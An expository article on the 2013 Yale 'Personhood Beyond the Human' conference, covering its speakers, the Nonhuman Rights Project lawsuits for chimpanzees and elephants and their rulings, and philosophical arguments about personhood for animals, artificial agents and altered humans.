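# The "Personhood Beyond the Human" conference at Yale, December 2013

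## How the conference came about and who took part

Personhood Beyond the Human was a three-day conference at Yale University in New Haven, Connecticut, on 6 to 8 December 2013. Philosophers, lawyers, scientists and campaigners discussed whether nonhuman beings can be persons and whether the law should recognise any of them as such. Most talks were about animals, especially chimpanzees. A smaller number covered artificial intelligence, technologically altered humans, and "uplift", the idea of using technology to raise the intelligence of other animals. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank, organised the event with Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and two Yale working groups, one on animal ethics and one on technology and ethics.

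### The IEET and its 2011 programme

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004 to promote the use of technology for human freedom and flourishing. The institute has close ties to transhumanism, a movement whose supporters want people to be free to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Anyone who expects heavily altered humans or thinking machines needs a definition of personhood that does not depend on species.

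In *The Difficult Questions of 'Personhood'* (2009), Mike Treder, then the institute's managing director, used a series of overlapping sets to work through who counts as a person. He began with humans and persons as the same set, then moved some profoundly brain-damaged humans out of the set of persons and most great apes into it. He left out some apes for the same reason he had left out some humans. He then added whales and dolphins, some "cyborgs" (his word for enhanced humans, computer-based life and robots with artificial brains), and finally corporations, because the law counts them as persons too. He also raised uplift, and he ended by promising a workshop on the subject. The Yale conference, which may or may not have grown out of that promise, covered nearly the same list.

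In February 2011 the IEET (2011) announced a programme called Rights of Non-Human Persons, led by George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and bioethicist on its board. The programme was narrower than Treder's sketch and left out robots and cyborgs. Its mission statement covered great apes, cetaceans (whales and dolphins), elephants and parrots. The institute based its case on self-awareness, intentionality, creativity, symbolic communication "and many others", and claimed a right to liberty for animals with these traits. It said that nobody should enslave or torture them, experiment on them, confine them unduly or put them in danger of an unnatural death. It also said that they should live in their natural habitats or, where that was impossible, in the best conditions that captivity allows, such as a sanctuary.

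The programme had four aims: to refine the definition of a person, to support brain research into the mental processes behind personhood, to persuade the public that some animals are persons, and to produce evidence for that view. The first two left open whether any animals are persons, while the last two presupposed that some are.

Before the conference, Dvorsky included a critic's view in *When does an animal count as a person?*, an article he wrote for the science and technology site io9. He described a checklist by the bioethicist Joseph Fletcher, whose fifteen items included self-control, a sense of past and future, and concern for others. The philosopher John Shook replied that no such list can cover every human, including newborns and people in a coma, without also covering frogs and gophers. Shook preferred to leave the concept of personhood unchanged and protect animals from cruelty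 on grounds of compassion.

The objection is a problem only for someone who wants a list that fits all humans and few animals. Treder had already accepted that the list would exclude some humans, whereas Lori Marino, a neuroscientist whom Dvorsky interviewed for the same article, personally regarded every animal with a brain as a person.

### Persons in morals and persons in law

When the programme began, Dvorsky said that some animals "meet the criteria of legal personhood". The criteria he had in mind were moral ones, since a company is a legal person even though it has no self-awareness. Participants used the word in both the legal and the moral sense throughout the conference, and a few definitions help distinguish the two.

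A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs the car's owner, because nobody owes the car anything.

A person, in the moral sense, is a being with the high moral status that people usually give to humans. Many people grant a dog some moral status but still accept that a vet may put down a healthy stray when no one will take it in, which they would not accept for a homeless child. The speakers mainly disagreed about which traits give a being the higher status.

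A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A bakery that trades as a limited company can own a van and be sued by a customer, even though it is not a living being. The law has also denied this status to human beings, as when it treated enslaved people as property. More than ten years after the conference, Prall (2025), in *Animal Rights Before Legal Personhood*, still thought that writers on animals had misunderstood the legal concept.

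A moral agent can be responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe something, whether or not it is responsible for its own acts. Most adults are both, but a two-year-old is a patient and not yet an agent. If she drops a neighbour's phone in a pond, she doesn't deserve punishment, but the neighbour would be wrong to hit her.

The IEET wanted animals to have the protection owed to moral patients, which some critics missed. PJ Media's *Does a Chimpanzee Deserve to Be Called a 'Person'?* (2013), a comment piece from the weekend of the conference, quoted a blogger who argued that if an elephant were a person, it ought to have the vote, which is absurd. But being a person does not entail having the vote, since small children are persons and do not vote.

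### Organisers, endorsers and funders

The IEET's pages on individual talks all list the same four organisers. An interview page that the IEET posted before the event lists only three, leaving out the technology group, and gives the dates as 6 and 7 December. The event ran a day longer, since several talks took place on the 8th.

The role of the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that seeks legal rights for animals through the courts, is less clear. Cook's preview for the news site BioEdge, *Yale to host conference on non-human personhood*, listed it as a sponsor. The official description, which PJ Media reproduced, listed it as an endorser, and Dvorsky used the same word afterwards. "Endorser" is probably right, because the group's own page for Marino's talk credited only the four organisers.

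Steven Wise, the lawyer who founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, gave a keynote address. Its science director, Lori Marino, and its communications director, Michael Mountain, also spoke. That same week, the group had asked New York State courts to free four captive chimpanzees, and the lawsuits drew much of the attention at Yale.

The only source on the conference's funding is an attendee who wrote for the Primate Rescue Center, an animal sanctuary, and reported that the Terasem Movement Foundation and the Arcus Foundation paid for it. Annette Lanjouw, a vice president of Arcus, and Bruce Duncan, Terasem's managing director, were both on the programme. Duncan brought a talking robot called Bina48, the only robot on the programme. Terasem's co-founder, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, was an announced speaker. Six months after the conference, IEET's *The Colbert Report /w Martine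 Rothblatt and BINA48* (2014) described her as a trustee of the institute. There is no evidence that the funders chose the topics.

### From the announcement to the programme

In the official description, the organisers promised an event about animals, "including great apes, cetaceans, and elephants", with contributions from neuroscience, behavioural science, philosophy, ethics and law, but did not mention machines. In his own announcement for io9, *Peter Singer and David Brin to speak at animal personhood conference*, Dvorsky wrote that artificial intelligence and robots would one day need personhood too, "lest they be abused, exploited, and left unaccountable". Abuse and exploitation happen to moral patients, while accountability applies to agents, and a machine might be one without being the other. Cook, who previewed the conference for BioEdge, also saw its scope as wider than animals,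 and expected animal rights activists alongside human enhancement enthusiasts interested in robots and aliens.

Most of the dates in the table below come from the IEET's *Personhood Beyond the Human* (2013), a series of short pages, one for each talk, which the institute continued into January 2014. Some speakers also wrote their own accounts, including Schwartz in *Personhood Beyond the Human* (2013), Davis in an article of the same title (2013) and Chopra in *The Personhood Beyond the Human Conference* (2013). A few titles come from the printed agenda, through The College Fix's *Professors Push To Consider Animals Equal To Humans*.

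| Day | Speaker | Title or subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 6 Dec | Peter Singer, philosopher, Princeton (keynote) | "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer" | IEET |
| Sat 7 Dec | Steven Wise, Nonhuman Rights Project (keynote) | The chimpanzee lawsuits | Primate Rescue Center |
| Sat 7 Dec | Lori Marino, Nonhuman Rights Project | "The Science of the Nonhuman Rights Project" | Nonhuman Rights Project |
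| Sat 7 Dec | Annette Lanjouw, Arcus Foundation | "The Politics of Species" | IEET |
| Sat 7 Dec | Andrew Fenton, philosopher, California State University, Fresno | "Chimpanzee dissent and trapdoor clauses" | IEET |
| Sat 7 Dec | Robert C. Jones, philosopher, California State University, Chico | "What Might a Species-Free Ethics Look Like?" | IEET |
| Sat 7 Dec | Saskia Stucki, legal scholar, Basel | The "animal person" as a third kind of legal person | IEET |
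| Sat 7 Dec | Wynn Schwartz, psychologist, Harvard Medical School | "What is a Person and How Can We Be Sure?" | Schwartz |
| Sun 8 Dec | Michael Mountain, Nonhuman Rights Project | "I Am Not an Animal" | IEET |
| Sun 8 Dec | Steve Fuller, sociologist, Warwick | Whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is still fit for purpose | IEET |
| Sun 8 Dec | Samir Chopra, philosopher, City University of New York | "Personhood for Artificial Agents: What it teaches us about animals' rights" | IEET |
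| Sun 8 Dec | Daryl Wennemann, philosopher, Fontbonne University | "Posthuman Personhood" | IEET |
| Sun 8 Dec | Karen Davis, United Poultry Concerns | The "provocative elitism" of personhood for animals | Davis |
| Sun 8 Dec | Bruce Duncan, Terasem, with Bina48 | Questions from the audience | IEET |
| Sun 8 Dec | David Brin, science fiction author | Uplift (closing talk) | IEET |
| Day unknown | Lori Gruen, philosopher, Wesleyan | "Rethinking Personhood: Recognizing sameness and valuing difference" | The College Fix |
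| Day unknown | George Dvorsky, IEET | Consequences of legal personhood for animals | IEET |

"Speciesist" in Singer's title refers to speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

The talks that dealt mainly with machines, altered humans or uplift were all on the Sunday. Accounts of the other talks differ. Dvorsky was pleased that so many speakers argued for species other than apes, cetaceans and elephants, while Davis, who spoke about chickens, came away saying that primates had been the focus. Both impressions are reasonable. Several speakers defended sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, as the trait that matters, and a great many species have it. But the much-discussed lawsuits concerned chimpanzees.

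Dvorsky's announcement also listed Rothblatt, the robot ethicist Wendell Wallach, the bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn and James Hughes. There is no known account of a talk by any of them. A photograph in Dvorsky's report shows Hughes at Yale with IEET colleagues, but not that he spoke. Jessica Rubin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, had a slot on the agenda, but this shows only that the organisers planned for her to speak. If Rothblatt, Wallach and Hughes did speak, more of the conference may have been about machines than the table suggests.

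### Press coverage and the surviving record

Early press coverage was hostile and focused mostly on Singer. In April 2013, The Washington Times (2013) led with his views on newborn babies and took its account of the programme from LifeSiteNews, an anti-abortion news site. During the conference, PJ Media's columnist wrote that the idea of animal personhood "lampoons itself", but acknowledged that the treatment of self-aware animals raises real ethical questions. The College Fix presented the conference as a debate over whether humans are better than animals.

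Later coverage was friendlier. In the Netherlands, ScienceGuide's *The next generation abolitionists* (2013) was mostly about the lawsuits and a book that Lanjouw had co-edited. The New York Times ran an article on nonhuman personhood on 9 December. The newspaper had interviewed Gruen, according to a notice from her university, *Gruen Considers Humanity of Non-Humans* (Carlisle, 2013).

The best independent source is *One of us?* (2014), a news article from the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA). Its reporter photographed Wise and Singer at the conference, summarised Singer's address and interviewed a law professor who opposed the lawsuits. It does not cover the other speakers.

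The fullest report is by Dvorsky, who had founded the programme on non-human persons, helped to organise the conference and spoke at it. He wrote the report for io9, and the IEET reposted it. He called the weekend "extremely affirming" and covered twelve speakers, himself included, most of them in a few sentences. He left out Lanjouw, Mountain, Fuller, Wennemann and Duncan. For the first four of these, the main written evidence is an abstract, which shows what the speaker intended to argue but not how the audience responded. Recordings show more than the abstracts. The IEET linked to a video of Singer's address, Schwartz linked to videos of the presentations, and Davis (2014), in *Personhood Beyond the Human Conference at Yale University*, told readers where to watch hers.

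Dvorsky's summaries are also imprecise in places. He reported Schwartz as arguing that persons should be capable of four kinds of motive: pleasure, self-interest, aesthetics and ethics. Schwartz's own draft is much less demanding. In it, an undisputed example of a person has all four, but other beings may fall short of that example and still count as persons. Schwartz published a version of the talk the following September as *What Is A Person And How Can We Be Sure?* (2014), so readers can check the argument directly.

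## The case for animal persons and how courts answered it

### Singer on humans and persons

Peter Singer opened the conference with an address, "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer". The title refers to the distinction between humans and persons, which he had defended for decades, notably in *Practical Ethics* (1979). A human, in the biological sense, is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which a genetic test can confirm. Singer uses "person" for a rational being that is aware of itself as existing over time, a definition that goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke.

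Singer argues that if a dog and a child feel equally intense pain for equally long, the pain is equally bad, because species matters no more here than race or sex. For killing, he also considers whether a being knows it has a future, because such a being can want to go on living, and killing it frustrates that wish. By his definition, beings with this awareness are persons. Most adult humans qualify, and he thinks chimpanzees do too, but newborn babies do not because they have no idea of a future yet.

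This result explains much of the hostile press coverage. Singer thinks that killing a newborn is less wrong in itself than killing a person, and many people take that as a sign that the argument is flawed. He doesn't conclude that a baby's pain counts for less, or that strangers may kill a baby whose parents love it.

The IEET report quoted one sentence from the address: "Animals are an end unto themselves because their suffering matters." This claim about moral status covers any animal that can suffer, so even a hen that does not meet Singer's definition of a person has a claim on people not to hurt her.

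### Wise's legal strategy

Steven Wise, the other keynote speaker, needed to persuade judges. He had set out his thinking in *Legal Personhood and the Nonhuman Rights Project* (2010), three years before his first lawsuits. He defined legal personhood as the capacity to hold at least one legal right. Whatever lacks that capacity is a legal thing, which exists in law only for the benefit of persons. His model was the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man who arrived in England in 1769. Somerset's supporters used habeas corpus to challenge his captivity, and the judge, Lord Mansfield, freed him in 1772. In Wise's account, the ruling turned Somerset from a legal thing into a legal person.

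Habeas corpus suited Wise's purpose because someone else can bring the case on the captive's behalf, so a chimpanzee does not have to understand the proceedings. It is also part of the common law, which judges develop case by case, so they could extend it without waiting for a legislature.

Wise offered judges an argument from liberty and an argument from equality. The first is that the law protects people's freedom because they are autonomous, meaning they can choose how to live. If chimpanzees can too, the law should protect their freedom for the same reason.

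The argument from equality starts with a human who has no autonomy. Wise used the case of Beth, a ten-month-old girl in Massachusetts who was in an irreversible coma after a car accident. The state's highest court held in 1992 that a person does not need cognitive ability to have basic liberties. If Beth has rights and an autonomous chimpanzee has none, the reason must be species, which Wise thought an irrational basis for rights.

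The two arguments fit together awkwardly, because the first is based on autonomy and Beth had none. Wise answered that autonomy is enough for rights but that a being might also qualify in some other way. He did not clearly explain what that other way was, which his critics later emphasized.

At Yale he stressed that he was asking only for negative rights, which require others to leave a being alone, such as the right not to be locked up. He also denied that rights bring responsibilities. "Children have lots of rights," he told the audience, "but without the responsibilities." His 2010 article had made this point in legal terms, arguing that a right to bodily liberty protects its holder from what others might do, so the holder doesn't need to understand it or choose anything.

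### Four chimpanzees and a stack of affidavits

The Nonhuman Rights Project filed its first suits in New York the week of the conference, on behalf of four chimpanzees. Tommy lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. Hercules and Leo were at Stony Brook University, where researchers used them to study how walking on two legs evolved.

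In its petitions, the group objected to keeping the chimpanzees captive, whatever the conditions, and asked the courts to send them to a sanctuary. It did not accuse anyone of cruelty, as Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of New York's highest court, stressed when he reviewed the cases in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). (An amicus brief is a submission by someone outside the case who wants to help the court.)

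Lori Marino showed the Yale audience the evidence, a stack of scientists' sworn statements as thick as a phone book. The scientists testified that chimpanzees have a sense of self, are aware of others, solve complex problems and can do "mental time travel", meaning they remember past events and imagine future ones. Marino said the group had no bias towards chimpanzees and had started with them because the evidence was strongest for them.

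All three trial judges turned down the petitions. According to the IEET report, one of them told Wise, "What a great argument. You lose!", though this is probably a paraphrase. Joseph Sise, the judge in Tommy's case, called the argument very strong, said he did not agree with it, and wished Wise luck.

### The rulings

The group appealed, and later brought cases in other states, several on behalf of elephants. It has not yet won an animal's release. The table lists the main rulings.

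| Date | Court | Animals | Vote | Main reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2014 | New York appeals court, Albany | Tommy | Unanimous | Chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties |
| Jan 2015 | New York appeals court, Rochester | Kiko | Unanimous | A sanctuary is still confinement |
| Jul 2015 | New York trial court, Manhattan | Hercules and Leo | One judge | The 2014 ruling was binding |
| Jun 2022 | New York Court of Appeals (the state's highest court) | Happy, an elephant | 5–2 | Habeas corpus is for humans, who can bear duties |
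| Jan 2025 | Colorado Supreme Court | Five elephants | Unanimous | No US court had recognised an animal as a person |
| Oct 2025 | Michigan Court of Appeals | Seven chimpanzees | 3–0 | Animals are property and outside the political community |
| Jul 2026 | Michigan Supreme Court | The same seven | One recorded dissent | Declined to hear the appeal |
| Oct 2026 | Pennsylvania Superior Court | Five elephants | No recorded dissent | Elephants are property, and any change is up to the legislature |

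The reason courts have repeated most often is that animals cannot bear duties. The Albany court reasoned in 2014 that society grants rights in exchange for a promise, spoken or implied, to accept responsibilities. This is a version of social contract theory, the idea that political obligations come from an agreement among members of a society. Chimpanzees cannot keep such a promise, so the judges concluded that they should not have the right to liberty. The majority in Happy's case made the same point about animals in general.

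The Rochester court held instead that habeas corpus is for getting out of confinement altogether, and that Kiko would only be moving from one enclosure to another. Wise replied that courts had often used the procedure to move people who were not convicts, such as children, from one keeper to another. That is a good answer on the law, but sanctuary care requires someone to provide food, land and vets for decades, which is much more than leaving an animal alone.

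Other judges relied on the rule that animals are property. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025), writing for the Michigan appeals court, traced the rule back to William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. He rejected the comparison with slavery because enslaved people had always been persons, and it was a crime for the law to treat them as property. Few people would now dispute that, but it defeats the comparison only if being human is what made them persons, which was the question before the court. Ackerman also worried that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point".

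In Pennsylvania, Kunselman (2026) decided the elephants' case, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, in a few pages. She called the elephants "chattels", an old word for movable property, and adopted the trial judge's opinion, which had relied partly on dictionary definitions of "person".

By 2025 the Michigan judges could say that courts had "uniformly declined" to extend habeas corpus to animals. That record is slightly weaker than it sounds, because several of the courts based their rulings partly on who had the authority to decide. The Manhattan judge, Barbara Jaffe, had to follow the Albany ruling. The Michigan appeals court said that only the state's supreme court could change the rule, and the supreme court then declined to take the case. New York's Court of Appeals and Colorado's Supreme Court had the power to change the law, and both ruled on the question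 itself and refused to extend habeas corpus to animals.

A few judges have disagreed. When New York's highest court refused to hear Tommy and Kiko's appeal in 2018, Fahey agreed with the result but questioned the reasoning. In his 2026 brief, he still holds that a being's right to liberty should depend on what it is like, particularly its autonomy, and not on whether it bears duties. Two of his former colleagues, Jenny Rivera and Rowan Wilson, dissented in Happy's case.

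Justice Elizabeth Welch was the dissenter in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). She doubted that Blackstone's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law. She also pointed out that the Michigan precedents on animals as property concerned hunting and dog ownership, not whether an owned animal could ever seek release. The Nonhuman Rights Project filed a *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) on 6 August.

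Hawaii's Supreme Court heard the most recent case, about two elephants who have spent decades at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari and Vaigai, on 9 November 2026. Their enclosure covers 1.5 acres, according to Angarone's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (2026). Lower courts had dismissed the petition, and the group's lawyer asked the justices only for a hearing on whether the elephants may go free.

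### Infants and the argument from duties

If rights depended on bearing duties, a week-old baby would have no right to liberty, because she cannot make promises, obey laws or answer for what she does. A stranger who locked her in a shed would not be violating any such right. Nobody on either side accepts that, so the argument that rights depend on duties needs some addition that gives babies rights too.

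The Albany judges acknowledged that some individuals cannot bear duties but said that humans can do so "collectively". In 2017, when Tommy's and Kiko's cases came back, another New York appeals court said that people who cannot bear duties are still persons because they belong to the human community.

In February 2018, seventeen philosophers told New York's highest court that courts had conflated different theories of personhood. Two of them, Andrew Fenton and Robert Jones, had spoken at Yale. Thirteen, including Andrews and Comstock, later expanded the brief into a book. *Chimpanzee Rights* explains that the courts began with species, moved to the social contract and ended with community membership, changing what they meant by "person" as they did so.

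The philosophers rejected species membership as arbitrary, because a biological label does not explain why its bearers deserve rights. They argued that the other theories of personhood leave room for Tommy and Kiko. A social contract cannot be what makes someone a person if babies are persons without having agreed to anything. And if membership of a community is enough, opponents have to explain why it should exclude a chimpanzee who has spent his life among humans and depends on them for everything.

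Welch applied the same test to the Michigan ruling. She cited a brief in which Gary Comstock, Adam Lerner and Singer wrote that no classical social contract theorist had derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. Locke, for example, thought that people have natural rights before any government exists.

The best defence of the courts comes from Richard Cupp, a law professor at Pepperdine University and a critic of the lawsuits. In *Human Responsibility, Not Legal Personhood, For Nonhuman Animals* (2015), he argued that rights and duties belong together at the level of a whole society, and that no chimpanzee, however clever, meets the human norm of a responsible adult. Babies don't meet it either, but in his view they are included because they are other people's children, and because every adult was once a baby and may one day lose the ability to reason.

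This gives good reasons to include every human, but much less reason to exclude animals. Suppose one extraordinary chimpanzee learned to keep promises and accept blame. If the norm for the species decides the matter, she would still have no rights, even though she could do everything the duties argument requires. The argument would then depend on species again rather than on duties.

Cupp also worried, more persuasively, that if courts award personhood for mental ability, later generations might begin to measure disabled people by the same standard. He did not accuse Wise of wanting this, and Wise's view that autonomy is sufficient but not necessary for personhood is meant to prevent it. But Wise had also written that he had never encountered a rational argument for giving someone like Beth personhood merely because she was human. A judge who accepted the demand for equal treatment could,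 in principle, meet it by lowering Beth's status instead of raising Tommy's. Andrews and colleagues took this danger seriously, rejecting any definition of a person that would exclude a human and acknowledging that comparisons with animals have a long history in racism and in contempt for disabled people.

### The dispute over criteria

Many of the speakers at Yale who wanted more protection for animals doubted Wise's emphasis on autonomy. Lori Gruen told the audience that science could not prove that great apes are persons, because personhood is a "normative" concept. She meant that to call a being a person is to say how others ought to treat it. Marino's affidavits can show that a chimpanzee remembers yesterday, but concluding that a being with memories ought to be free requires a moral argument, which no experiment can provide. Wise tried to supply that argument by appealing to values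 that judges already held. Gruen thought that the capacity to suffer mattered more than any special ability.

Robert Jones agreed that sentience matters, especially the capacity for pain. So did Saskia Stucki, who proposed the "animal person" as a new legal category alongside human beings and organisations such as companies. She thought sentience was probably a good place to draw the line because it implies vulnerability. This criterion has a clear advantage over autonomy, since it includes nearly all babies without making an exception for them. It also includes hens, pigs and probably fish, which makes it far more disruptive. Cupp predicted that a victory for chimpanzees would lead to claims on behalf of such animals. Jonathan Lovvorn, a litigator for the Humane Society of the United States, thought judges would anticipate those claims. In remarks that Davis reproduced in *Personhood Beyond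 the Human*, he called the group's arguments academically powerful but "just not feasible" as a legal strategy.

Fenton compared animals to children in medical research. A six-year-old cannot give informed consent to a trial, but she can pull her arm away from the needle, and doctors often have to take her refusal seriously. Fenton argued that animals can dissent too, and that researchers should not destroy their ability to do so. An animal does not need a theory of its own rights to refuse, so Fenton's proposal requires less of it than most definitions of a person do.

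Welch's dissent includes an example of what such a demand might look like. Bruno, a chimpanzee caged at a biomedical facility, had learned some American Sign Language. When the researcher Mark Bodamer asked for his name, Bruno signed "KEY OUT". Bodamer signed that he did not understand and asked him to sign again, and Bruno repeated the signs more clearly. This is one man's recollection, and people have long interpreted apes' signs generously, though most animals that want to get out of a cage make that clear without signing.

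Karen Davis, who founded United Poultry Concerns to campaign for chickens, objected to any ranking of species by human-like traits. She thought it neither logical nor fair to compare an adult animal with a human child or a disabled person. To her, a hen is a competent mother, not a failed attempt at being something else. In *Animal Personhood* (Davis 2014), she accepted that working for great apes was legitimate, provided it did not come at the expense of other animals. She feared that those others would count for little until they had "proved" themselves in decades of painful experiments.

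This last point is a problem for a strategy that relies on laboratory evidence, since some of the proof that animals deserve freedom comes from studying them in captivity. Davis herself showed some of the habit she criticised when she read her audience a story about a hen called Freddaflower, who used to preen in front of a full-length mirror and seemed to know that she was looking at herself. Recognising oneself in a mirror is a standard test for human-like self-awareness. Marino's defence was that chimpanzees were only a starting point, which answers Davis's complaint if later cases extend to other animals, as they have so far to elephants.

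### Riddle on whether moral standing is enough

Dorothy Riddle (2014) took up the same problems in *Evolving Notions of Nonhuman Personhood*, published that September in the journal issue that followed the conference. She agreed with Davis that tests often favour species that resemble humans. Dogs rely on smell, for example, so a mirror test may reveal little about their self-awareness, and elephants passed the test only when researchers gave them a mirror eight feet square. She added that humans have a conflict of interest when they decide which animals count, because each animal they include creates new duties for them.

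She is less careful with her terms than with her examples. She first equates being a person with having moral standing, her term for moral status, but later says that an animal with only sentience would have limited moral standing without being a person. She also says that legal personhood requires moral standing, although she mentions corporations, which are legal persons and cannot be hurt.

Riddle mainly asked whether recognising an animal's moral standing would change how people treat it. She thought recognition was necessary but not sufficient. Almost everyone agrees that all humans are persons, yet by the estimate she cited, nearly 30 million people were living in slavery. She therefore wanted education first and, after a period of voluntary change, laws that courts could enforce.

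Stony Brook won its case but said it would stop experimenting on Hercules and Leo, two of the first four chimpanzees. In 2018 they moved to a sanctuary in Georgia, without any court having called them persons. Tommy, another of the four, went from New York to the DeYoung Family Zoo in Michigan, the zoo in the later lawsuit. He died there, alone in a building, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project.

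## The arguments about machines, altered humans and uplifted animals

The speakers who discussed machines, altered humans and uplifted animals asked whether such beings could ever be persons, and how anyone could tell. Most of these beings did not exist, unlike the four living chimpanzees on whose behalf Steven Wise went to court.

### Chopra on artificial agents

Samir Chopra approached the subject through commercial law. He and the lawyer Laurence White had written *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), a book about programs that act on someone's behalf. If a travel program buys a flight without first showing its owner the offer, and there is a dispute, a judge has to work out who agreed to the contract.

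One solution is to treat the program as a legal person that made the contract itself. In a separate paper, Chopra concluded that this was neither necessary nor desirable. The law already has rules for people who act for others, which is why a shop has to honour its assistant's sales. In *the law of artificial agents*, Chopra described the book's aim as a theory of legal agency "with or without legal personality". A court could therefore hold the owner to the deal without treating the program as a legal person.

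In his abstract for the Yale conference, he also wrote that legal personhood for artificial agents, and perhaps even moral personhood, was "not a conceptual impossibility". He added that existing law might already have room for "a form of dependent legal personality". An earlier paper by Chopra and White helps explain the phrase. Some legal persons, such as companies, children and adults without mental capacity, may need someone else to act for them. A program with this status could own the money it earned while a human trustee signed its contracts.

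The claim is plausible, but it has little to do with whether anyone can wrong a program. A reader of Chopra's blog joked that captive apes would be persons if they formed a corporation, "say Apes In Zoos", but the corporation would be the person and the apes would still be property.

Chopra also had moral consideration in mind. The IEET report quoted him as saying that people can go on exploiting animals because they regard them as "not-persons". He saw the same danger for artificial agents and concluded that personhood is a pragmatic notion. On this view, people decide to treat a being as a person rather than discover that it is one, and they should judge that decision by its effects.

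Calling a being a person can benefit it only if it has something to gain or lose. A chimpanzee might get out of a cage that way, but a spreadsheet would gain nothing. Farmers and laboratories also find it useful to regard animals as things, so a pragmatist still has to explain whose interests count. Two days after his talk, Chopra (2013), in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, called the subject "a live issue, both philosophical and legal". It remains one. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, finds that neither practical benefits nor moral worth yet justifies legal personhood for AI.

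### Biology and the material of a mind

Daryl Wennemann began with altered humans. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had warned that biotechnology could change human nature and undermine equal rights. Wennemann thought the traditional concept of a person could survive such changes if people separated two meanings of "human". In his abstract, also in *Personhood Beyond the Human*, he distinguished the biologically human from the morally human, meaning persons, and put forward two propositions:

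- All biologically human beings are morally human.
- Morally human beings do not have to be biologically human.

For Wennemann, being human is enough to make someone a person, but it is not required. A newborn baby is therefore a person, which she is not under Singer's definition, and a robot or an alien might be one too. New York's judges later agreed with Wennemann about babies but refused to extend personhood to animals.

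Wennemann did not explain in his abstract why every biological human is a person, and his view of robots depends on the reason. If the reason is that humans can think and choose, it does not cover every human, because some cannot. If being human is enough on its own, a robot would have to qualify on some other ground, and he did not name one.

Wennemann was cautious about whether such robots could exist and, following Kant, distinguished theoretical possibility from real possibility. A mountain fifty kilometres high is theoretically possible because the description contains no contradiction, but on Earth the rock at its base would give way under the weight. Wennemann held that persons who are robots, computers, aliens or genetically altered humans are theoretically possible, and that nobody knows whether they are really possible. Chopra's claim about conceptual possibility likewise establishes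 only theoretical possibility. But altered humans seem out of place on Wennemann's list. A woman with one edited gene is surely still human, and he did not indicate how many edits would change that.

Linda MacDonald Glenn, a lawyer and bioethicist, and her sister Jeanann Boyce questioned the legal split between persons and property and asked whether the physical material of a mind matters. Glenn had worked on both problems for years. Her master's thesis, *Biotechnology at the Margins of Personhood* (2002), described an attempt to patent a "humanzee", part human and part chimpanzee. The biologist Stuart Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied for the patent in 1998 to provoke a debate. The US patent office refused because the invention was too close to a human being, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids owning human beings. Yet no American court or legislature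 had defined "human being".

Glenn proposed treating personhood and property as points on a continuum, and thought that some transgenic animals and artificial intelligences would deserve to count as persons. A continuum suits a creature that deserves more protection than an object and less than a child. It is less helpful when the law must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the maker of a humanzee may sell it.

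If surgeons replaced a man's damaged brain tissue, piece by piece, with devices that did the same work, nobody would say that he became property after the first operation. If he still thought and felt after the last one, it is hard to see why he should lose his rights because his brain was now made of silicon. But the example assumes that he would still feel, and nobody knows whether he would.

### Schwartz's paradigm case

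Wynn Schwartz offered a method, taken from the psychologist Peter Ossorio, for finding exactly where people disagree about personhood. According to Schwartz, NASA asked Ossorio in the mid-1960s how anyone would know whether a green gas on the moon was a person if it spoke to an astronaut. A definition based on having a human body would not help answer that question.

A paradigm case formulation starts with an example that nobody disputes and then changes its features one at a time. Schwartz illustrated this with families. Almost everyone accepts that a married couple living with their son and daughter are a family. Some people will disagree if the household is two husbands and a dog, or three best friends who make their big decisions together. People who disagree can then identify the change they object to, though they may never settle the argument.

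For Schwartz, an undisputed person acts deliberately. She pursues a goal, knows she is pursuing it and has chosen to. Her life forms a "dramaturgical pattern", an intelligible story in which people who know her can tell when she is acting out of character. She also uses language, without which an onlooker could not easily tell that she had considered an option she rejected.

Schwartz also distinguished four kinds of reasons for acting. Someone might leave a party because the music hurts her ears (hedonic), because she has an exam in the morning (prudent), because the speeches are clumsy (aesthetic) or because she promised to drive a friend home (ethical). Schwartz thought that all sentient animals probably have hedonic and prudent motives. Aesthetic and ethical motives require the ability to choose, so he took any act that springs from them as evidence of personhood. He allowed that there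 might be a fifth kind of reason.

The table applies Schwartz's account to a chimpanzee, his dog Banjo and an imaginary robot. The robot talks fluently, keeps its promises, looks after its battery and prefers elegant proofs to clumsy ones, but nothing ever feels good or bad to it. The entries for the animals follow Schwartz's opinions where he gave them. The last row gives the result of the sentience test, which several other speakers favoured.

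| | Chimpanzee | Dog | Robot without pain or pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate action | Probably | Yes | Yes, if it is aware of what it does |
| Intelligible life story | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Language | Apparently not, though its gestures may come close | No | Yes |
| Hedonic reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prudent reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aesthetic and ethical reasons | Undeveloped or absent | Uncertain | Yes |
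| Result on Schwartz's account | A "primitive" person, perhaps | Has some qualities of a person | Close to the undisputed case |
| Result of the sentience test | Matters morally | Matters morally | Does not matter for its own sake |

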